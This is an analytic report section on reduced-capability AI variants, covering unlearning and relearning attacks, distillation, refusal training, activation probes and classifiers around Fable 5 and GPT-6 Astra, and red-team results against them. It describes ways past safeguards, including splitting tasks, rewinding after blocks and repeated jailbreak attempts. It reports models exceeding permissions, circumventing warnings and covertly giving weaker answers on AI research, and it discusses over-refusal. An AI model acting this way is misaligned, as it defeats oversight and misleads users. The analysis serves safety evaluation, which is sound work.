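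Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU did more than hide the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated jailbreak search against Yi-34B with one question from each subject. The search got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

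Both tests were fairly easy to pass. A probe reads only the activations, which RMU scrambles, so it can miss knowledge that remains in the weights. The jailbreak test used only two questions, which is a very small sample. Deeb and Roger cite later research in which people writing jailbreaks by hand got harmful information out of RMU models that had resisted many automated attacks. Li and colleagues suspected that RMU obscured knowledge more than it erased it, since they had changed only three layers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity text it was supposed to have forgotten, its score recovered.

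That recovery does not settle whether the knowledge was still there, because the fine-tuning could have taught it again. Deeb and Roger designed a test to separate the two explanations:

1. They collected facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century.
2. They made the model unlearn all of them.
3. They retrained it on four-fifths of the facts.
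4. They tested it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining had never mentioned.

Retraining a model on the year of a treaty cannot teach it the year of an unrelated earthquake, so if the model then gives the earthquake's year correctly again, that information must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger found that most of the knowledge could be recovered after unlearning. They tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, with historical dates, general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. After unlearning, they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. Whenever unlearning had done little harm to the model's other knowledge, accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the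 same retraining.

The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one recovered to 53%, it would be back to 88% of the original score. But if guessing alone scores 25%, the model would have regained 28 of its original 35 points above guessing, or 80%, which is still far from removal. On historical dates, Deeb and Roger also tried strengthening RMU until the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of what it was meant to forget.

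They also checked that retraining on some facts didn't reveal the others. They invented names and birth years, and a model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the rest. When they first taught the model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, recovery stayed below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Facts learned through recent fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. This is a reason to be cautious about tests that use invented facts, since models learn dangerous biology mainly from pretraining.

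A model that passes this test could still contain the knowledge, for example if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network. The test also covers only separate facts. Deeb and Roger say a version for a skill such as coding would be hard to build, because practising one part of a skill improves the rest. Their results therefore provide little evidence on whether unlearning could remove hacking skills that a model acquires through practice.

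Later research helps explain why the knowledge returns. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erasing a concept often leaves a network's weights close to their old values. Fine-tuning on unrelated material then moved the weights consistently along the same line as the erasure had, which random drift would not explain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that when a method works mainly on a model's outputs, the model's final stage can learn to ignore a piece of knowledge almost completely without changing how much of it the earlier layers carry.

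The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that researchers who attacked models unlearned on WMDP concluded that existing methods were not meaningfully more robust than safety fine-tuning. If so, developers should assume that most unlearned models have something closer to a trained refusal than a missing capability.

### Training a model to resist relearning

Since further training is the main weakness, a developer can try to prepare the model for it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made the first prominent attempt with a method called TAR. They begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. Their training program then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on dangerous text, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack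 would work less well. It repeats this with many kinds of attack, while a second term in the formula preserves general ability:

minimise λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

The first term is the average success of the simulated attacks, the second is the damage to the model's other abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell quickly. Training the model to make its predictions on dangerous subjects as uncertain as possible worked much better, and eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

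Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps in tests with up to 26 different attacks. They assumed that an attacker would not use a large share of the compute needed for the original training, since someone with that much could train an unrestricted model anyway. But many plausible attackers have enough compute for far more than 500 fine-tuning steps, though far less than pretraining requires. Deeb and Roger also point out that Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests showed the method was vulnerable to one common type of fine-tuning.

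Other claims of resistance have done poorly in independent tests. Deeb and Roger searched more widely for training settings that worked against a model protected by a method called RepNoise, and they recovered as much accuracy as they could get by fine-tuning the original model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama model and found that none could prevent relearning once the testers tried a wide enough range of settings. Some methods slowed the attack, but only when the testers trained gently.

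The testers fine-tuned on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and measured accuracy on 255 others. Some WMDP questions draw on the same facts, so the model may have learned some of the answers during fine-tuning rather than recovered them. This matters much less to a developer assessing whether an attacker could get the knowledge than to a scientist studying where it came from.

The strongest recent results are more encouraging, though the attacks were light. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a method called BECON on Zephyr-7B. After unlearning with an ordinary method, NPO, the model answered 26% of WMDP biology questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on 60 examples raised its score to 63%, almost exactly what Li and colleagues had measured for Zephyr before any unlearning. With BECON added, the model scored only 36% after the same attack.

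If these scores are comparable, BECON prevented the return of roughly 70% of the knowledge that came back with NPO alone. The attack on BECON used 60 examples, whereas O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 300 million tokens.

Other improvements reduce recovery without eliminating it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tested an addition called MCU, which works on minor components of a model's activations that other methods often neglect. Adding it to RMU and similar methods lowered accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP after relearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that its method, DareU, slowed relearning compared with older methods but fell short of a model retrained without the forget set. That test used information about invented authors, the kind of recently taught material that Deeb and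 Roger found easier to remove.

Researchers also disagree about how well sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) works. SAM trains a model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the forgetting. The survey reports a claim that SAM combined with NPO is as robust as TAR, without the compute needed for TAR's simulated attacks. In the tests of MCU, however, SAM's benefits were small and inconsistent.

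Nearly all of this research used models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, so there is little evidence about how the methods would work on a leading model. Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one might make the forgetting last longer, but it would lose much of the cost savings.

### Served models, downloads and fine-tuning services

Li and colleagues intended RMU for models that stay on the company's servers. The developer applies unlearning just before it makes the model available, and customers can send only text. If someone gets past the refusals and classifiers, the model usually produces nonsense about the dangerous subject. Skilled people have still recovered some of the hidden knowledge through jailbreaks, but they have to do so without access to the weights.

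That protection ends once the weights can be downloaded, because attackers can then retrain the model themselves. Li and colleagues say that RMU does not address this risk. Stealing the weights has the same effect, so a developer that relies on unlearning should guard the variant's weights almost as closely as the full model's.

Fine-tuning services fall between the two cases. The company keeps the weights, but customers supply text that changes them. A malicious customer could upload text meant to restore the dangerous knowledge, and the company could try to catch this by screening uploads.

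Screening is less useful against accidental relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back removed content, which should not happen with a model that never learned it. A company could therefore upload its customer-service records for fine-tuning and unknowingly restore some of the removed knowledge.

Two methods from 2026 did better on this problem, again with small models. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that its method, JensUn++, prevented the knowledge from returning when testers trained the model further on material it was supposed to keep. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) added update-matched unlearning to RMU and other methods. This addition reduced recovery after both harmful and ordinary fine-tuning, and helped the model learn an unrelated task involving news articles. That combination is useful for a fine-tuning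 service, whose customers pay for a model that can still learn.

A developer can also run the unlearning again after each customer's fine-tuning and test the result before the customer uses it. This would cost more and might erase knowledge that a legitimate customer wanted, especially if the customer was a vaccine company that had just taught the model about viruses. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users the original model, but the developer would still have to keep that model safe under premise 5.

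### Use in released models

None of the main restricted releases of 2026 is known to have relied primarily on unlearning. Their developers describe other measures, such as using classifiers and omitting cyber training. Reliance on unlearning is harder to rule out for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic did not explain how it tried to reduce that model's cyber abilities.

Developers may use some unlearning without announcing it, and it could be a worthwhile extra layer behind a classifier. A company that published a model's weights and relied mainly on unlearning would need much stronger evidence. Before release, it should at least let outsiders attack the model with far more than 60 examples and a wide range of training settings.

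## Releasing a smaller or distilled model

Unlearned knowledge tends to come back because the old weights still hold most of it. A developer can avoid this by abandoning those weights and training a new model to imitate the old one's answers. In this method, called distillation, the old model is the teacher and the new one is the student.

Developers already distil large models into smaller ones to cut running costs, so a company that needs a safer model may already have been planning to train a smaller one. Smaller models are also usually weaker, which makes them obvious candidates for release when the largest model crosses a risk threshold. Judging by OpenAI's 2026 models, small size alone seems to give little protection, and only for a short time.

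### How a student learns

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one token that actually comes next. In distillation, it learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The standard loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

L = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and qᵢ is the student's. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. The training program adds it up over all positions in the text and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

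Suppose a question has three possible answers. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085.

If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, the loss falls to about 0.001. The student now gives the highest probability to the same answer as the teacher. It has also learned that the second answer is about twice as likely as the third, which it would not have learned from the correct answer alone.

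A student that starts from random weights learns only from this training. If none of the text concerns virology, the student has little chance to learn what the teacher learned about it. But a student that becomes good at chemistry and laboratory practice may still be able to work out part of a dangerous method. A developer may instead start with a small model that has already been pretrained, and that model may have learned from the virology papers directly.

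### Distilling an unlearned model

Keeping dangerous subjects out of the distillation text would require sorting all of it, which is the laborious part of filtering. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, avoided this by making the teacher model unlearn those subjects before distillation. The text can then include them, because the teacher's outputs no longer convey anything useful about them.

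They began by showing why the student needs new weights. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student relearned the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher did.

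An experiment with arithmetic, in which the unwanted skills were multiplication and division, had the same result. A variant can therefore relearn dangerous knowledge quickly even if its answers match those of a model that never had that knowledge, so testers would have to try retraining the variant.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the ideal teacher with models treated with RMU or one of two other unlearning methods. Distilling these into students with random weights made relearning considerably slower, in some cases nearly as slow as for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A worse teacher produced a student that was less resistant to relearning. In the arithmetic test, this happened with RMU, which left the teacher only 62% accurate at the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for the best method.

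Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper procedure called UNDO:

1. Unlearn the dangerous subject with an ordinary method.
2. Damage a copy of the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
3. Distil the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy has recovered its useful abilities.

The second step sets the copy's weights to

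θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is a set of random numbers like those a new model starts with, α controls how much of the old model survives, and β scales the noise. The researchers set β to 0.1 and tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. At α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Greater damage gives more resistance to relearning but takes more computation to repair.

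At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. It also held up much better than RepNoise and SAM, two earlier attempts to make unlearning last. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, but far more computation than ordinary unlearning. If the same proportion held for a model that cost $500 million to pretrain, the reduced variant would cost another $300–400 million.

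That might be worthwhile, because a developer can use UNDO after discovering that its model is over a threshold. But Korean is much easier to separate from English than weapons biology is from medicine. Lee and colleagues also reported better resistance on the WMDP weapons-related questions, though tests on models of this size are weak evidence of how the method would work on a leading model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

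A student can also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a student on these sequences, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, and some of its replies began with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and demonstrated it in a small open-weight model.

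The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the two came from different base models, probably because a subtle pattern in the numbers is linked to the same trait only in models with a common origin. A student of a different size cannot share its teacher's starting weights, so a smaller variant should be fairly safe from this kind of transfer. A same-size variant is more exposed, as with UNDO's student, which begins as a damaged copy of its teacher.

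Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. If that is right, distillation that updates all the student's weights carries much less risk. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

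The cat experiment also transferred a preference, and numbers that can pass on a liking for cats might not pass on knowledge, such as the steps for making a toxin. Subliminal learning is therefore a greater concern when the full model is risky because of its behaviour, such as deceiving its users, than when it is risky because of what it knows.

### Whether danger shrinks with size

In July 2026 OpenAI released three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three High in both biology and cybersecurity. This was the first time OpenAI had given this rating to the smaller models in a family.

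Hacking ability fell by roughly one model generation with each step down in size. On 63 difficult hacking challenges, Sol scored 96.7%, Terra scored between Sol and the older GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and the still older GPT-5.4. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Terra scored close to GPT-5.5 and Luna close to GPT-5.4.

By that measure, Luna could meet premise 2, that the variant gives outsiders no more than a model already judged acceptable. GPT-5.4 was already on sale and was about as good at hacking. But OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.4 High, so that model was acceptable only with suitable safeguards, and Luna needed them too.

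Size made less difference in biology. All three models beat OpenAI's 31% expert benchmark on questions about fixing failed virology experiments, with Sol scoring highest at 55.5%. Terra scored highest on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, with 84.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, against an expert benchmark of 80%. OpenAI suspects that this test has become too easy to separate its best models, so Terra's lead probably means little, but its score does show that a cheaper model can keep enough knowledge to beat the expert benchmark.

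Dangerous knowledge may shrink faster than general ability as models get smaller. If larger models gain more from specialised text, as Roland and colleagues suggested, a smaller model should lose specialist knowledge of virology before it loses the ability to write a clear letter. OpenAI's biology results show no clear sign of this, but they can't rule it out, because scores near a test's maximum hide differences between models. Comparing the two declines would require harder tests of both dangerous knowledge and general ability, run on models that differ only in size.

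Newer small models soon catch up with older large ones. In July, GPT-5.6 Terra could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. By late October its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, had reached the Critical threshold at half the price, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The model reached the threshold even though OpenAI still recommended larger models for the most complex coding.

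| Model | Release in 2026 | Price per million output tokens | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July | $10 | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $50 | Critical |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October | $5 | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | $10 | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $40 | Critical |

Price is only a rough guide to size, since a company can also cut prices by running a model more efficiently or accepting less profit. But the table shows that an ability OpenAI first found in its most expensive model was available at a tenth of the price within eight weeks. OpenAI also applies the safeguards it built for Astra to GPT-6.1 Terra, and nearly all the protection now has to come from them.

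Smaller size did make a difference in one category. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public OpenAI model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. It does not give Sol, the smaller model, that rating. Releasing only Sol would do little to reduce that danger, which comes mainly from OpenAI's own use of Astra.

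### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within limits set by users. It sometimes carried on with a task or turned to outside tools without permission. One day later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as a way to gain time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra by then, about seven weeks after Sol.

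The published comparisons don't establish that Sol is a reduced version of the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, although the timing suggests it. When OpenAI advertised "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price, it was comparing Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale since early September. That comparison doesn't show how close Sol came to GPT-6.1 Astra.

Sol was close to the older Astra in capability. Digital Trends reports that it matched Astra on a programming test called DeepSWE and came within 2.1 percentage points of it on a test of operating a computer. Astra kept its lead on a test of scientific work, but it cost $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol. For the price of 1,000 tasks on Astra, a user could run about 4,350 on Sol. The lower price helps a laboratory with a small budget, but it also helps a criminal who wants to try the same attack on thousands of companies.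 A smaller model would also be easier to run if someone stole its weights, because it needs fewer chips.

Sol behaved worse than the older, larger Astra (almost certainly GPT-6 Astra) on two tests, though much better than its own predecessor, GPT-6 Sol. In a stress test of safety when using a computer, Sol failed 4.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Astra and 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol. It tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of tests, compared with 17.4% for Astra and 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol. A developer therefore can't assume that a smaller model will be more obedient.

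How OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Sol is not publicly known. OpenAI calls it an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol, which could mean more post-training of the same model, a new model trained separately, or a model distilled from a larger one. OpenAI's descriptions of related models do not show which of these it did. The training chapter of the GPT-5.6 card covers all three sizes together and mentions varied data, filtering and reinforcement learning, but not distillation. The training chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is just as general.

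If Sol were distilled from GPT-6.1 Astra, testers would need to check whether it had inherited the tendency to exceed its permissions that kept Astra from being released. If OpenAI trained Sol separately, there would be no inheritance from Astra to check for. For outsiders to judge, OpenAI would have to disclose whether Sol was distilled, from which model, and whether the two shared starting weights.

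## Refusals and classifiers around the same weights

Filtering, unlearning and distillation all change a model's weights. A developer can release a reduced variant much sooner by leaving the weights alone and controlling which requests the model answers. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5. OpenAI took a similar approach in September with the public version of GPT-6 Astra. Such safeguards are easy to adjust after launch, but anyone with an account can try to get past them, and premise 3 of the release argument, on determined adversaries, then depends on them.

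### Training a model to refuse

To train a model to refuse, a developer writes rules about what it should and should not help with, then collects requests of both kinds. The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning, scoring its answers against the rules. A refusal scores well if the request is for a self-spreading computer worm, but badly if the user wants to remove a worm from an office network.

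OpenAI trained Astra on a mixture of real and invented conversations about biology. For cybersecurity, it also built practice environments in which the model used software tools, to teach it to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers. OpenAI included jailbreak attempts in the training so that the refusals would be harder to get around.

Refusal training scores a model on what it does, so declining to write an attack scores just as well whether or not the model could have written it. The model therefore gets no reward for forgetting how to write one. It also needs some knowledge of a subject to recognise a dangerous request about it. The model learns when to use an ability, but the ability remains in the weights.

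Astra's results under different access settings confirm this. With default access, the model completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw can be exploited. With Daybreak Blue, the access setting for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. On simulated attacks, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The default figures may reflect classifiers as well as refusals, but approving a customer doesn't give the model new abilities, so it must already have been able to do these tasks.

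OpenAI also trained a stricter setting into Astra for accounts it considers high-risk. In this setting, the model declines most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. A suspected criminal, an ordinary customer and a vetted defender can therefore get three different levels of help from the same weights.

Stricter refusals also stop some honest users. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most serious requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice Sol's rate.

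### Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5: $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The difference between the two products was in the safeguards. For cybersecurity, Anthropic checks Fable 5's traffic in stages:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activations on every request and looks for signs of harmful cyber use.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.
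3. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request and a notice tells the user which model replied. In the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the customer's software has turned on the fallback.

In its simplest form, a probe calculates

s = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. This takes very little computing power because the model has to produce the activations anyway. The activations may also reveal what a request is about when its wording hides it. The more expensive second model only has to read what the probe flags, much as O'Brien and colleagues used a word list to spare their classifier most of the training data.

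Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful cyber conversations, some of them altered to resemble jailbreaks, and on attacks generated by automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

The system worked well when users didn't try to hide what they were doing. On ExploitBench, the test involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. For these users, that is almost exactly what premise 2 requires.

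Fable 5 also has a classifier to detect attempts by outsiders to distill it. A competitor that collected enough of Fable 5's answers could use them to train a student model with many of the same abilities and none of the safeguards. When a request looks like part of such an attempt, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 instead.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and the developer decides which mistake it prefers. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

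Dangerous requests are rare, so even a small error rate affects far more honest users than attackers. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it will block about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it could catch. Widening the margin catches more disguised attacks but makes this ratio worse. In cybersecurity, much of what Anthropic classifies as low-risk dual use falls inside the margin, including benign work Anthropic would prefer to allow.

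The margin was widest in biology and chemistry, where most requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch. Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer sure that was enough. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without task-specific training. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill, and a classifier that blocked only obvious weapons questions might miss that use.

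Anthropic's launch figure, a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, averages over everyone from people who never ask about biology or security to people who ask about little else. If biologists accounted for 1% of sessions and all of those sessions triggered a fallback, they would add only one percentage point to the total. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief interpreted the 5% as a false-positive rate and said that his team had seen far more legitimate requests blocked. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic's figure covers sessions of every kind and his team was testing security questions. Routine terms such as "CVEs", the catalogue entries for known software flaws, often triggered the fallback. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards a little too "trigger-happy", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic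 walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Later revisions made the classifiers stricter for cybersecurity and looser for biology. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after its suspension in June, it added a cyber classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic has also narrowed the biology classifier, which now blocks far fewer benign requests but still blocks dual-use material.

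Anthropic said in September that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the drop to a rule change that lets users look for software flaws but not develop exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers became. The rule change also weakens premise 2 for flaw-finding requests, since they no longer go to an older model. Opus 5 already allowed such searches, but it was weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos 5.1.

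### Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

Before launch, Anthropic asked testers to get past the cyber safeguards and complete realistic attacks, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so if an attempt failed, it was probably because the safeguards had stopped it rather than because the task was too hard.

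The launch announcement said that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, those hours were spent attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The two sets of safeguards differed because a probe has to be trained on a particular model's activations. Fable 5 had its own smaller private bounty.

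| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
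| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

The bounty participants faced limits that a real attacker might not. They had no API access, so they could not heavily automate their attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Identity checks and the short duration of the private bounty also limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself.

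AISI's result is the most worrying, given how little time it took. Within hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably complete a long one. They were still improving the method when Anthropic released the model. AISI cautioned that the time it spent is not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks. The safeguards evidently did better against old methods than against experts developing a new one. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

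Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, compared with 5% with Fable 5. Someone blocked by Fable 5 could therefore take a simple task to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's stronger safeguards matter most for difficult work, such as the Firefox exploits, where Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8.

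Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Several days would give little protection if Anthropic needed a month to respond, the time assumed in *An Example Safety Case*. If an attacker kept a jailbreak secret, Anthropic would have to spot the misuse in its traffic. The tests support the claim that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards takes skill and time, but not that determined adversaries cannot do it. They provide no evidence about the biology classifiers, which face different requests.

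### GPT-6 Astra's public version

OpenAI emphasized refusal training more for Astra than for GPT-5.6. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These requests were deliberate attempts to trick the models, so the results do not show how often Astra answers prohibited cyber requests in general.

The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. The system card describes a set of jailbreak tests whose prompts came from attacker models told to defeat those earlier models. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data. It ran the tests without Astra's classifiers, so a jailbreak that worked on the model alone might still fail in the product.

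An attacker can also try again. If Astra refused each attempt with an independent probability of 91.5%, it would withstand ten in a row with probability 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 41%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 59%, the probability would be 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 0.5%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each failure and models refuse some requests much more reliably than others. Still, repeated attempts can get past a model that usually refuses, which is why OpenAI also runs a test that the model passes only if it withstands every attempt, and why it doesn't rely on refusals alone.

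Astra's misuse classifiers work in two stages, like Fable 5's. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model trained on OpenAI's safety rules decides whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's activations as it generates the answer. If the classifier detects likely harm, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has finished. OpenAI trained the refusals and the classifiers separately so that a weakness in one would be less likely to appear in the other.

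Attackers can spread a job over several conversations or accounts, so OpenAI lets its monitoring use more context for high-risk users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the stricter refusal setting for these accounts as another response to dual-use risks. Both measures depend on OpenAI identifying the right accounts, and a careful attacker may look like an ordinary customer.

When OpenAI attacked the complete system, previously known cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got the system to help develop exploits, and added protections against them. One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. OpenAI's testers could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safety rules, so an outsider would probably need more effort to find the same weaknesses.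 Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

The results for the biology safeguards were more mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. Its answers to the remaining harmful requests may not all be equally dangerous, but the refusal rate is well below what premise 3 would require if refusals were the only protection.

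### The dispute over hidden limits on AI research

When Fable 5 launched, it gave deliberately weaker answers if it detected that a user wanted help with frontier AI development, and it did not tell the user. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This was the only restriction hidden from users at launch. The restrictions on biology and cybersecurity came with a visible notice from the start.

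Researchers objected within hours. If Fable 5 gave poor advice on training a model, they could not tell whether it had made a mistake or the safeguard had intervened, and they might abandon a good idea because of a bad answer. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

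Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would get in the way of using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The broad biology blocks could do so, but the hidden safeguard is less likely to have affected such work because Anthropic aimed it narrowly at the development of leading AI models.

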